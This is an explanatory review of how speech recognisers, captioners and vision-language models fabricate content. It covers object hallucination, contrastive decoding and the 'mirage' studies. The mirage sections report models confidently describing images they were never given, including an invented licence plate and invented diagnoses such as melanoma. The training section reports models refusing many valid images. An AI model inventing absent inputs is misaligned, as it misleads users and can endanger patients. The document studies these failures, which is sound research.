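Quiet or hoarse speech can give a speech recognition model weaker evidence of what was said, even when the speaker reads a familiar sentence. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper small and medium on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands such as "Alexa, what time is it?" Word error rates were significantly higher for the 25 people with dementia than for the 30 with normal cognition, but not for the 28 with mild cognitive impairment. The gap was smaller with Whisper medium.

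Loudness, voice quality and the share of silence in a recording all predicted errors. Speakers with dementia spoke more quietly and slowly than the control group, but silence made up a smaller share of their recordings, so longer pauses can't explain their higher error rate. Cohn and colleagues did not count fabrications, and they left out the people with the most severe impairment, who struggled to read the commands in full.

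### Stuttering and the choice of correct text

As with aphasia, a transcript of stuttered speech can keep every repetition or give only the intended sentence, so it isn't obvious which words count as inserted. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored 11 recognisers against both kinds of transcript for 3,430 recordings of people who stutter.

| Recogniser | Uses its earlier text? | Error against intended words | Error against exact words |
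|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Yes | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Yes | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA CTC | No | 27.4% | 17.2% |

The NVIDIA CTC model ranks first when scored against the exact words spoken and fifth when scored against the intended words. Canary and Whisper use the text they have already generated to smooth over repetitions, so they score better when the reference transcript leaves repetitions out. A researcher who scores only against the intended words would count the second "I" in a faithfully transcribed "I I" as an insertion. High insertion rates for people who stutter could therefore reflect accurate transcription as easily as fabrication.

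The same smoothing can introduce words that no one said. One speaker said "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff", and Canary wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". The decoder replaced the fragment "bur" with a word that sounds vaguely similar and fits English better. The CTC model wrote "bu", which is slightly wrong but lets the reader see that something unusual was there. Toyin and colleagues recommend choosing a model by its purpose, since dictation requires the intended words and speech therapy requires the exact words spoken.

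### Languages with little training data

For languages that were rare in its training, Whisper can make more errors than there are characters in the correct transcript. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. The character error rate was about 0.01 for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 1.81 for Amharic, 1.58 for Khmer and 1.44 for Somali.

A rate above 1 proves that the output contains inserted text. Each of the $N$ characters in the correct text can be substituted or deleted, but not both, so $S + D$ can never exceed $N$. The insertions must account for everything beyond that:

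$$\frac{I}{N} = \text{CER} - \frac{S + D}{N} \;\geq\; \text{CER} - 1$$

For Amharic, Whisper therefore inserted at least 0.81 characters for every character in the correct text. The true figure is higher if Whisper transcribed any of those characters correctly.

Inserted characters aren't necessarily fabricated sentences, however. Zolkepli let Whisper choose the language, so some of the output may be in another language or script. An Amharic letter usually stands for a whole syllable, which takes two or more letters in the Latin alphabet. A perfect transcription in Latin letters could therefore score close to 2 without any invented words. Somali already uses the Latin alphabet, so this can't explain its rate of 1.44.

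Loops are another possible explanation, since one or two long ones among a language's 20 clips could raise its average above 1. They occurred in 0.9% of large-v3's clips across the 58 languages and in 4.7% of turbo's. Turbo's error rate on the typical language was close to large-v3's (0.078 against 0.075), but its average over all languages was much higher (0.511 against 0.305). The published rates don't separate loops from invented sentences or text in the wrong script, so someone who reads Amharic, Khmer or Somali would have to check the transcripts.

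## Image captions that name objects which are not there

Fabrication is easier to count in image captions than in transcripts of unusual speech, because an object is usually either in the picture or not. The standard method comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had labelled 80 kinds of object. Their measure, CHAIR, finds the words in a caption that name one of these kinds, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It then looks for each object in the annotators' labels and in captions that people wrote for the same picture. This gives two rates:

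$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The second rate depends heavily on how many objects a caption names, and a captioner that names none gets a perfect score. If one mention in twenty is invented, independently of the others, 5% of captions that name one object will contain an invention, as will about 40% of captions that name ten.

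Captioning models from 2018 named an object that was not there in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates in detailed descriptions from three newer open vision-language models: 50.0% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 29.4% for InternVL3-8B and 22.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, these descriptions could run to 1,024 tokens, while the 2018 captions averaged about nine words. Rates also vary with the set-up, even for the same model. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports 21.6% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, probably because its captions were shorter, since both studies took the most likely word at each step. (The usual limit is 512 tokens, according to *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).) All three newer models are small, and the strongest current ones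 may do much better.

### Objects that usually occur together

In 2018, the object that image captioning models most often invented was a dining table, typically after the words "sitting" or "on top of". They also invented laptops when captioning pictures of cats, and sinks after the word "kitchen".

Rohrbach and colleagues trained two further models to find out where such errors came from. One predicted objects from the picture alone, and the other predicted the next word from the caption so far. A captioning model had described a picture of a plate of broccoli as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The language-only model's top prediction for the last word was also "fork", while the picture-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table.

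They then removed parts of one captioner step by step. Without its detailed map of where things were in the picture, it invented an object in 25.7% of captions, up from 14.2%. The more a version invented objects, the more its mistakes tended to resemble the language-only model's rather than the picture-only model's. The account of prior and evidence predicts this pattern for a captioner that extracts less from the picture.

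Unusual combinations of objects also raised the rate of fabrication. For one leading captioner, it rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test captions contained only pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. These pictures were atypical rather than sparse, because nothing was missing from them.

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, gradually removed information from a picture of a black banana by adding more and more random noise. The probability of "black" fell, and the model came to favour the usual colours, yellow and green. With noisy pictures, models also invented more objects that are common in COCO or often appear with the objects shown. These results illustrate the effect but do not measure its size, because the banana is a single picture and the published chart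 of accompanying objects covers only three that go with dining tables.

### Later words depend less on the image

Invented objects tend to come late. In the 2018 captions, they appeared on average at the sixth word of nine.

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, looked for the reason by running LLaVA twice at every step, once with the image and once without. They compared the two sets of next-word probabilities, $p$ and $q$, using the Hellinger distance:

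$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

This distance is 0 when the image makes no difference and 1 when the two sets have no word in common. It shrank as the caption grew, and after about 30 tokens, the model's first choice was usually the same with or without the image. The number of invented objects increased over the same stretch.

The shrinking distance, which Favero and colleagues call a fading memory, doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the picture, because the caption so far also describes what is in it. Once the caption mentions a chef, "kitchen" is likely with or without the picture. Favero and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a small distance can be harmless if the text already contains everything relevant.

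There is also another explanation for late inventions, which is that a captioner names the obvious objects first and then runs out. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, cropped pictures to the central third of their area and found that inventions came earlier in the caption. Cropping leaves fewer objects to describe but puts no extra text between the image and the caption, so fading alone would not predict this. In a second experiment, they added two sentences about the picture to the prompt, and inventions again came earlier. That result fits both explanations, because the added text uses up things to say and also separates the image from the caption. (They measured position relative to the caption's length, so neither experiment shows whether the total number of inventions rose.)

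Zheng and colleagues also gave three models five different prompts for each picture. On average, only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in just one of the five captions. The invented objects are therefore fairly stable, like Whisper's stock phrases, but they vary with the picture.

### Penalising uncertain words

An early remedy was to steer captions away from words the model was unsure about. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next-word probabilities. In all four captioning models they tested, objects named at high entropy were more often absent from the image.

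They built this into beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial captions, extends each by one word and retains the best. Normally the best are the most probable. Their version subtracts a penalty for accumulated uncertainty $u$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

To calculate $u$, they trained five copies of the captioner. If every copy spreads its probability evenly over the same words, the uncertainty comes from there being several suitable words. If each copy gives a different word 98% probability, the uncertainty comes from the models themselves. This second kind of uncertainty predicted invented objects better than the first.

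With the heaviest penalty on disagreement, the invented share of one captioner's object mentions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%. The captions also became less informative, with total object mentions falling from 7,328 to 6,493. These figures imply about 170 fewer invented mentions and 670 fewer correct ones, a ratio of about one to four. Penalising the other kind of uncertainty was worse. At the heaviest setting, 28.4% of outputs were false abstentions, in the form of generic captions such as "there is no image here to provide a caption ...".

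Like Whisper's filter for silence, the penalty also misses confident fabrications, such as "table" after "sitting on top of a".

### Contrasting the model with and without the image

Contrastive decoding compares the two predictions directly. It gives each candidate word $y$ the score

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+a)\log p(y \mid \text{image}, \text{text so far}) - a\log p(y \mid \text{text so far})$$

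where $a$ sets the strength of the contrast. At $a=0$ this is ordinary decoding. The formula can also be written as the word's ordinary log-probability plus $a$ times its support score.

Suppose a caption of a dimly lit black banana has reached "The banana is", and only two words are possible.

| | yellow | black |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the image | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the image | 0.60 | 0.40 |
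| Score at $a=1$ (natural logarithms) | −0.92 | +0.47 |
| Probability after the contrast | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The score is $2\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.9$ for "yellow" and $2\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.1$ for "black", so the contrast changes the ordinary model's output from "yellow" to "black".

Bayes' rule shows why. With the text so far held fixed, the probability with the image is proportional to $p(\text{image} \mid y)\,p(y)$. Substituting this into the score gives

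$$e^{\text{score}(y)} \propto p(\text{image} \mid y)^{1+a}\; p(y)$$

The prior appears once, as before, but the evidence is raised to the power $1+a$. Here the image favours "black" by 6 to 1, against a prior of 9 to 1 for "yellow". At $a=1$ the 6 becomes 36, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 for "black".

As in the "tank view" example, the contrast makes answers worse if the model's original probabilities were accurate. But a model may respond too weakly to the image, so that evidence that should shift its odds by a factor of 36 shifts them by a factor of only 6. Setting $a=1$ then corrects the error exactly. The method therefore assumes that models rely on their priors more than they should.

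Favero and colleagues made the contrast grow with the length of the caption to offset fading. Its strength at token $t$ is $a_t = e^{\lambda t}-1$. At their preferred $\lambda$ of 0.02, the strength is 0 at the start, about 1 after 35 tokens and 6.4 after 100. They switch the contrast off whenever the model gives its first choice a probability of at least 0.3, because otherwise it would penalize predictable words like "the".

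For short captions from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the share with an invented object fell from 18.5% to 13.2%, while coverage, the share of real objects mentioned, hardly changed (55.2% against 54.0%). For detailed captions from the 7-billion-parameter version, the share with an invented object fell from 35.6% to 28.8%, but coverage also fell, from 71.1% to 67.4%. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, coverage of short captions dropped by eight percentage points. One caption described a dog on a leash but left out the man holding it, presumably because the word "leash" already made a man likely.

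### Contrasting with a distorted image

Leng and colleagues' visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, replaces the prediction without an image with one from a noisy copy:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+a)\log p(y \mid \text{image}, \text{text so far}) - a\log p(y \mid \text{noisy image}, \text{text so far})$$

*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes two established ways to build the contrast, adding noise to the picture or removing it, and tests a third, editing it. All three are meant to degrade the picture to bring out the model's habits, so that the subtraction can remove them.

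A noisy copy may still show the banana faintly. If the model then gives "yellow" 0.75 and "black" 0.25, the contrast at $a=1$ gives "black" a probability of only 57%, because it cancels whatever evidence survives the noise. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *CONCOR* that the contrast helps a true word $A$ against a false word $B$ only if removing information from the picture lowers the probability of $A$ by a larger factor than that of $B$. If the two factors are equal, the words' relative odds stay the same, and if the factor for $B$ is larger, the contrast favours the false word.

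VCD's plausibility constraint discards every word less than a tenth as probable as the most likely word, so that the subtraction can't promote an absurd one. The second pass through the model slows generation, and *ClearSight* (2025) says that subtracting the language prior can make the text less coherent.

### What happens when the image shows nothing

If the picture carries no information about the next word, an ideal model makes the same prediction with and without it. The two terms of the original formula then contain the same probability:

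$$(1+a)\log p(y \mid \text{text so far}) - a\log p(y \mid \text{text so far}) = \log p(y \mid \text{text so far})$$

Contrastive decoding can sharpen weak evidence, but when the image provides no evidence, the strength $a$ cancels and only the prior is left. For a completely black photograph, the model still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the banana being yellow, whether $a$ is 1 or 100.

A black photograph can't make the model abstain either. "Cannot tell" is another candidate caption with its own prior, and the photograph leaves its score at that prior, as it does for other captions. That score would rise only if the model treated darkness as evidence for "cannot tell", much as a speech recogniser must treat silence as evidence for an empty transcript.

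The version that uses a noisy copy has the same limit if the model reacts to noise as it does to any other uninformative picture. Real models may react to the noise itself, and the score is then the prior plus the effect of that noise.

### Are the gains real?

This habit seems to explain much of VCD's reported success. The main benchmark, POPE, consists of questions about whether a given object is in a picture, and the correct answer is "yes" for exactly half of them. Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 (a score that combines missed objects with false alarms). Yin and colleagues found that noisy pictures make LLaVA-v1.5-7B answer "no" more often. Subtracting the prediction for the noisy picture therefore pushes the model towards "yes". This raises its accuracy on questions where it already said "no" too often.

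Their figures also show how often the model answered "yes" when asked about an absent object. Because half the questions concern absent objects, this rate equals the share of "yes" answers plus 50 percentage points, minus the accuracy.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Likeliest answer | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% |
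| COCO, random objects | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% |
| GQA, objects that often co-occur | Likeliest answer | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| GQA, objects that often co-occur | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% |

In the first comparison, object hallucination increased, and the model said that almost four times as many absent objects were present. Its accuracy still improved because it also recognised more objects that were there.

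Yin and colleagues then tried two sham remedies that ignore the image. Telling the model to answer "yes" if possible raised accuracy on the first set to 87.6%, and changing near-ties to "yes" raised it to 89.6%, higher than with VCD.

Favero and colleagues' gains on POPE may have a similar cause, although their method shifted the answers in the opposite direction. The older LLaVA model they tested answered "yes" to 84.0% of questions. Contrasting its predictions with those it made without the image cut this to 72.9%, while accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3%. Both methods moved the answers closer to an even split between "yes" and "no". This shift doesn't explain Favero and colleagues' results on captions, which contain no yes-or-no answers.

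The second criticism is that Leng and colleagues drew words at random both with and without VCD, but applied the plausibility constraint only with VCD. For one question about a mobile phone, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so random drawing wrongly returns "yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as likely as "no", and the answer is then always right. Yin and colleagues say that the constraint alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but across their nine comparisons on GQA it supplies about 70% of VCD's average gain.

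On captions, VCD did worse than simply taking the likeliest word. Yin and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-v1.5-7B while always choosing the highest-scoring word, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%. Bendre and colleagues got similar results with random drawing:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
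| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Likeliest word | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the contrast itself, and adding the contrast made every model worse. With random numbers of similar size in place of the contrast, the rate for LLaVA was 51.4%.

They also examined LLaVA's internal signals on POPE questions. From the eighth layer onwards, a simple classifier could detect whether the object was present, yet VCD pushed 96.5% of the model's false "yes" answers further towards "yes". The noisy pass still contained much of the information about the object's presence, so subtracting that pass removed the information.

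Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding carries no signal about hallucination, but their evidence supports this better for VCD than for the other methods. When a false "yes" was compared with a true one, VCD's adjustment favoured the false one less 52% of the time, which is close to chance. For self-introspective decoding (SID), which builds its contrast from the parts of the image the model attends to least, the figure was 69%. SID still pushed both answers towards "yes", so this weak signal helped little on yes-or-no questions.

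Chen and colleagues removed the yes-or-no problem by asking models to pick the object that was present from five options. They chose three of the four false options based on how often they appear with the objects in the picture. Their test uses 2,000 COCO pictures and includes AvisC, another method that changes the model's internal representation of the image.

| Method, on LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Contrast favours the true object | Accuracy at $a=1$ | Accuracy at $a=3$ |
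|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% of pictures | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

This is the best reply so far to the claim that contrastive decoding does nothing. VCD fails here too, but the other two methods help, and AvisC also helped on the three other models tested. Strengthening the contrast helps only when it nearly always favours the true object. Chen and colleagues sampled answers, so part of the accuracy gain may come from reduced randomness, but this can't explain how often the contrast favoured the true object.

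Other researchers still report improvements. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports up to 10.2% higher accuracy on POPE than choosing the most likely answer, but its method also balances "yes" and "no" answers better, so it is open to the same objection. The method in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) also reduced invented objects in captions when the model always output the most likely word, so neither random sampling nor a bias towards "yes" can explain that result.

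One of Chen and colleagues' five options was always correct, so they tested only pictures that contained the answer. Their results don't show that any of these methods helps when the answer is missing from the picture.

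## Vision-language models asked about an image they were not given

A vision-language model asked about a photograph it was not given has only the question to work from, and it should reply that there is no picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often describe the missing picture instead. When asked for a licence plate number, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas.

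A mirage is an answer that describes visual details without the model having received an image, and that shows no sign of doubt. The Phantom-0 question set measures how often models give such answers. It has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. Every question refers to an image, but the models received none. GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither, so it also counts confident answers that describe nothing visible.

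The researchers tested several versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude that were current in late 2025. Given only the questions, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Developers often include such instructions when testing vision-language models because the instructions improve accuracy when there is an image. When there is no image, the instruction is probably one more hint that the model was given one.

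Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, without providing an image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this skew to images being included in training collections because they show something noteworthy. The prompt stated that one image was attached, in the format that software uses to report attachments. The experiment therefore shows what the model invents when told it has an image, and is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary failed upload would lead to a diagnosis.

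### Failed uploads in current products

Asadi and colleagues ran these tests through the models' developer interfaces. The public chat apps acknowledged missing images more often, which suggests that they have extra safeguards. When "Number of attachments: 1" was added to the question, the apps again produced mirages at similar rates.

Newer models seem to do better. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. These prompts were not limited to images. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the results, reports that the model avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that that model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs". OpenAI and Google do not seem to have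 published a comparable rate for GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

Individual users still run into the problem. Ludditus (2026), in *Gemini's Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, describes asking Gemini to redraw an attached picture of a cat and a mouse. Nothing was attached, but Gemini produced a drawing. In *Kimi K3 completely broken multimodal capabilities*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that Kimi K3 described a screenshot of a web page first as a Windows command window and then as a competition leaderboard. Kimi's own website described the same screenshot correctly. Cursor may have failed to pass the image to the model, though the post doesn't establish this.

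### Is a mirage different from a hallucination?

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage differs from a hallucination. In their terms, a hallucinating model adds false details within a valid frame, such as a nonexistent fork on a real table. In a mirage, the frame itself is false because the model answers as though it had received an image, even if its answer is correct.

The distinction is useful for deciding what the model should have done. A good caption of the table would leave out the fork and describe the rest, but no description of a missing picture can be right. The distinction is less convincing as a claim about causes. In terms of prior and evidence, a mirage is what the model writes when the image contributes nothing, and the same is true of Whisper's "thank you" over silence. Some cases also fall in between, such as when a model receives another patient's X-ray and describes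 it as the one in question. And part of the false frame comes from the user, since "What is the license plate number shown?" already presupposes a picture.

The best evidence for a separate mechanism comes from comparing GPT-5.1's answers under two prompts. Asadi and colleagues gave it benchmark questions without their images, either unchanged or with a note that the image had been removed and that it should guess. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about pictures, the note lowered accuracy in 23 subject categories and raised it in five.

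The researchers infer that the model has two modes of operation, and the pattern is too consistent to be luck. But an unchanged question also looks more like the questions in the model's training data, so learned answers and habits may carry over more easily. The researchers did not examine the model's internal signals, and they acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism.

### Benchmark scores without the images

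Asadi and colleagues found that four models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed. The table uses their published counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the benchmarks. Its last column compares accuracy with and without images after subtracting the score of random guessing (25% with four options, 20% with five) from each.

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
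|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |

The correction matters most for VQA-RAD, another of the six, because its questions are all yes-or-no. A model that got 75% right with the images could keep two thirds of that score by guessing. Even after the correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more than half of its advantage over guessing on the three benchmarks in the table when it was given no images.

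Asadi and colleagues also state that the images always added less accuracy than the model had without them. On yes-or-no questions this is almost automatic, since a coin already gets 50% and leaves at most 50% to gain. Their own counts contradict the claim for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where accuracy was 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them. (The paper may have swapped this model's counts with those of GPT-5.1, in which case the claim holds.)

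Models can still score well without the image because the wording of a question can give away the answer, some wrong options are easy to rule out, and a common disease is a good guess. Some test questions have probably also leaked into training data. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to that benchmark.

To test how well a model can answer from such patterns alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions and answers from the ReXVQA benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model was released about nine months before the benchmark existed, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. The loss identity implies that a vision-language model trained on such questions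 would also gain little from using the X-rays.

One proposed method for cleaning benchmarks is to delete every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this left only about a quarter of the questions. A deleted question may still need its image, because three models guessing independently at random would together eliminate 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option ones.

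The remaining questions are also unusual. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing. The procedure probably selects questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, which would make the cleaned benchmark a severe test of grounding but a poor estimate of how well a model reads images in general. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

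### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model may also ignore an image it was given, and its answer need not reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such cases by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal signals of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

A probe needs labelled examples, but nobody can directly observe whether an answer used the image, so the researchers ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer with the image a mirage if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and grounded if the model said without the image that it could not answer. They discarded ambiguous cases. To keep the topic from predicting the label, they paraphrased each question four times and looked for paraphrases about the same image that received opposite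 labels.

On these matched examples, a linear probe of the model's main stream of signals was right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the response was right 45% to 67% of the time, and a probe that used the difference between the signals with and without the image was right 71% to 97% of the time.

The label can mislead in both directions. A model that examines a normal X-ray properly may still be labelled as producing a mirage if it gives the same "no" that it would have guessed. A model that admits an image is missing may still not rely on the image when there is one. The third probe's success is also partly circular, because its input and the label both come from comparing the same two runs. The signals also seem to cover the response, and a sentence such as "I cannot see an image" should be easy to tell from a diagnosis. The modest 57%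 to 75% result is therefore more informative.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. Cleaning up the wording of questions would help only with the first. They base the hypothesis mainly on their finding that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the wording gives the model little help. When they trained separate probes for questions that do and do not appear to need an image, accuracy stayed around 60%, which gives the hypothesis no further support.

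### Checking whether the image matches the question

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, leave the model alone and check its input. They built 19,004 test samples by showing questions from ten collections with four kinds of picture: the right one, a different one from the same field, an unrelated one, and a black rectangle. The check works as follows:

1. Simple pixel statistics identify blank and noisy images.
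2. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns the question into a list of numbers and does the same for each small patch of the image.
3. At every layer of CLIP, the check measures how similar each patch is to the question and averages the ten best matches.
4. From these averages it computes the level in the later half of the layers, the gain over the earlier half, and the slope across all layers. A relevant picture should match the question better in the later layers.
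5. It combines these three numbers with CLIP's usual similarity between the whole picture and the question:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,\text{whole} + 0.25\,\text{late} + 0.15\,\text{gain} + 0.10\,\text{slope}$$

6. If the score is below a threshold, the system returns a refusal and the vision-language model never has to answer.

Without the check, the 14 models had mirage rates from 57.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 75.0%. The check cut the rate to 7.5% for every model. Miah and colleagues calculate these rates over all samples, and a quarter of the samples had the right picture, so the highest possible rate is 75%. When only the invalid pictures are counted, the models answered 76% to 100% of the time without the check, and 10% of those pictures got past it.

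The rates without the check are probably too high, because the judge looked only for signs of uncertainty and would count a correct description of an unrelated picture as a fabrication. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate is equivalent to 98% of invalid pictures. Ahmed and colleagues also gave their judge a caption of the picture and found a rate of 45% for the same model. Differences in prompts may explain part of this gap, since an instruction to answer directly doubled the rate in one of their tests.

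The check correctly sorted 83.5% of samples into related, unrelated and blank. In another 7.5% of samples, it accepted an invalid picture. If the remaining 9% were all valid pictures that it rejected, it rejected 36% of the valid pictures. The true share is probably not far below that, because the check rarely missed a blank.

Analyzing the layers adds little, because a trained classifier that used only the similarity between the whole image and the question was right 82.1% of the time. For chest X-rays from ReXVQA, the score was no better than chance at distinguishing the right X-ray from another patient's.

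Strong models can do much of this checking themselves. When prompted to classify the picture before answering, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 15% of invalid pictures and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%. BLIP-2, an older and much smaller model, accepted all of them. Combining the model's own classification with the outside check let through 8% to 10% of invalid pictures, depending on the model. For strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8, the combination probably also rejected fewer valid pictures than the outside check alone, but the weakest models showed no sign of this gain.

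### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trained vision-language models to decline without outside help. Besides the weak penalty for ignoring the image, they blame the fact that ordinary training pairs every question with a suitable picture, so nothing in training determines the response to a blank or wrong one. They suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the pictures $v$ that usually accompany a question $q$:

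$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \sum_v p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)$$

Their method has two stages. The idea behind the first is to reward the model when the right image supports the answer more than wrong images do. It uses the support score of the correct answer $a$, with a blank image as the baseline:

$$A(v) = \log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \text{blank})$$

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{A(v_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} e^{A(v_k)}}$$

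Here $v_0$ is the right image and the other $K-1$ are wrong. A model that ignores images gives all $K$ the same score, so its loss is $\log K$, or 1.61 with five images. A model can lower this loss only by using the images. The blank term is the same in every score and cancels, so this stage cannot teach the model how to respond to a blank.

The training used a simpler version of the formula. Its first stage compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representations of five candidate images or sets of images, and involves no answers. The proof that a model cannot minimise the loss while ignoring the image does not cover this version. Training on the formula itself left mirages near their original level.

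In the second stage, each of 3,000 training questions appears four times, paired in turn with its true image, a blank image, a different image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model is trained to give the correct answer for the true image and to refuse for the other three. This resembles training Whisper on real speech alongside noise paired with empty transcripts.

They applied the method to ten models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The share of invalid pictures that led to a mirage fell in every run, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The true rates are probably lower both before and after, because human annotators confirmed only about 60% of the mirages that the judge reported in a sample. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the results were:

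| Picture shown | Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the right kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| True image | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The trained model still answers about a quarter of the questions paired with a wrong image of the right kind, mostly in X-ray collections, where the images look alike. A clinic would create the same situation if it attached the wrong patient's X-ray. The outside check also fails in these cases.

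It is also hard to predict how often the trained model will refuse to answer when it does have an image. Across the four runs, which differed only in their random starting point, it refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of true images. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Runs with fewer mirages tended to have more refusals. Developers can adjust the balance between the two afterwards by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut refusals of true images from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

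To find out which training examples matter, Ahmed and colleagues ran the second stage alone with different mixtures of examples. The table shows how often each model produced a mirage for each kind of invalid picture, and how often it refused a valid one.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, right kind | Unrelated | True image refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
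| True images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| True and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| True and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
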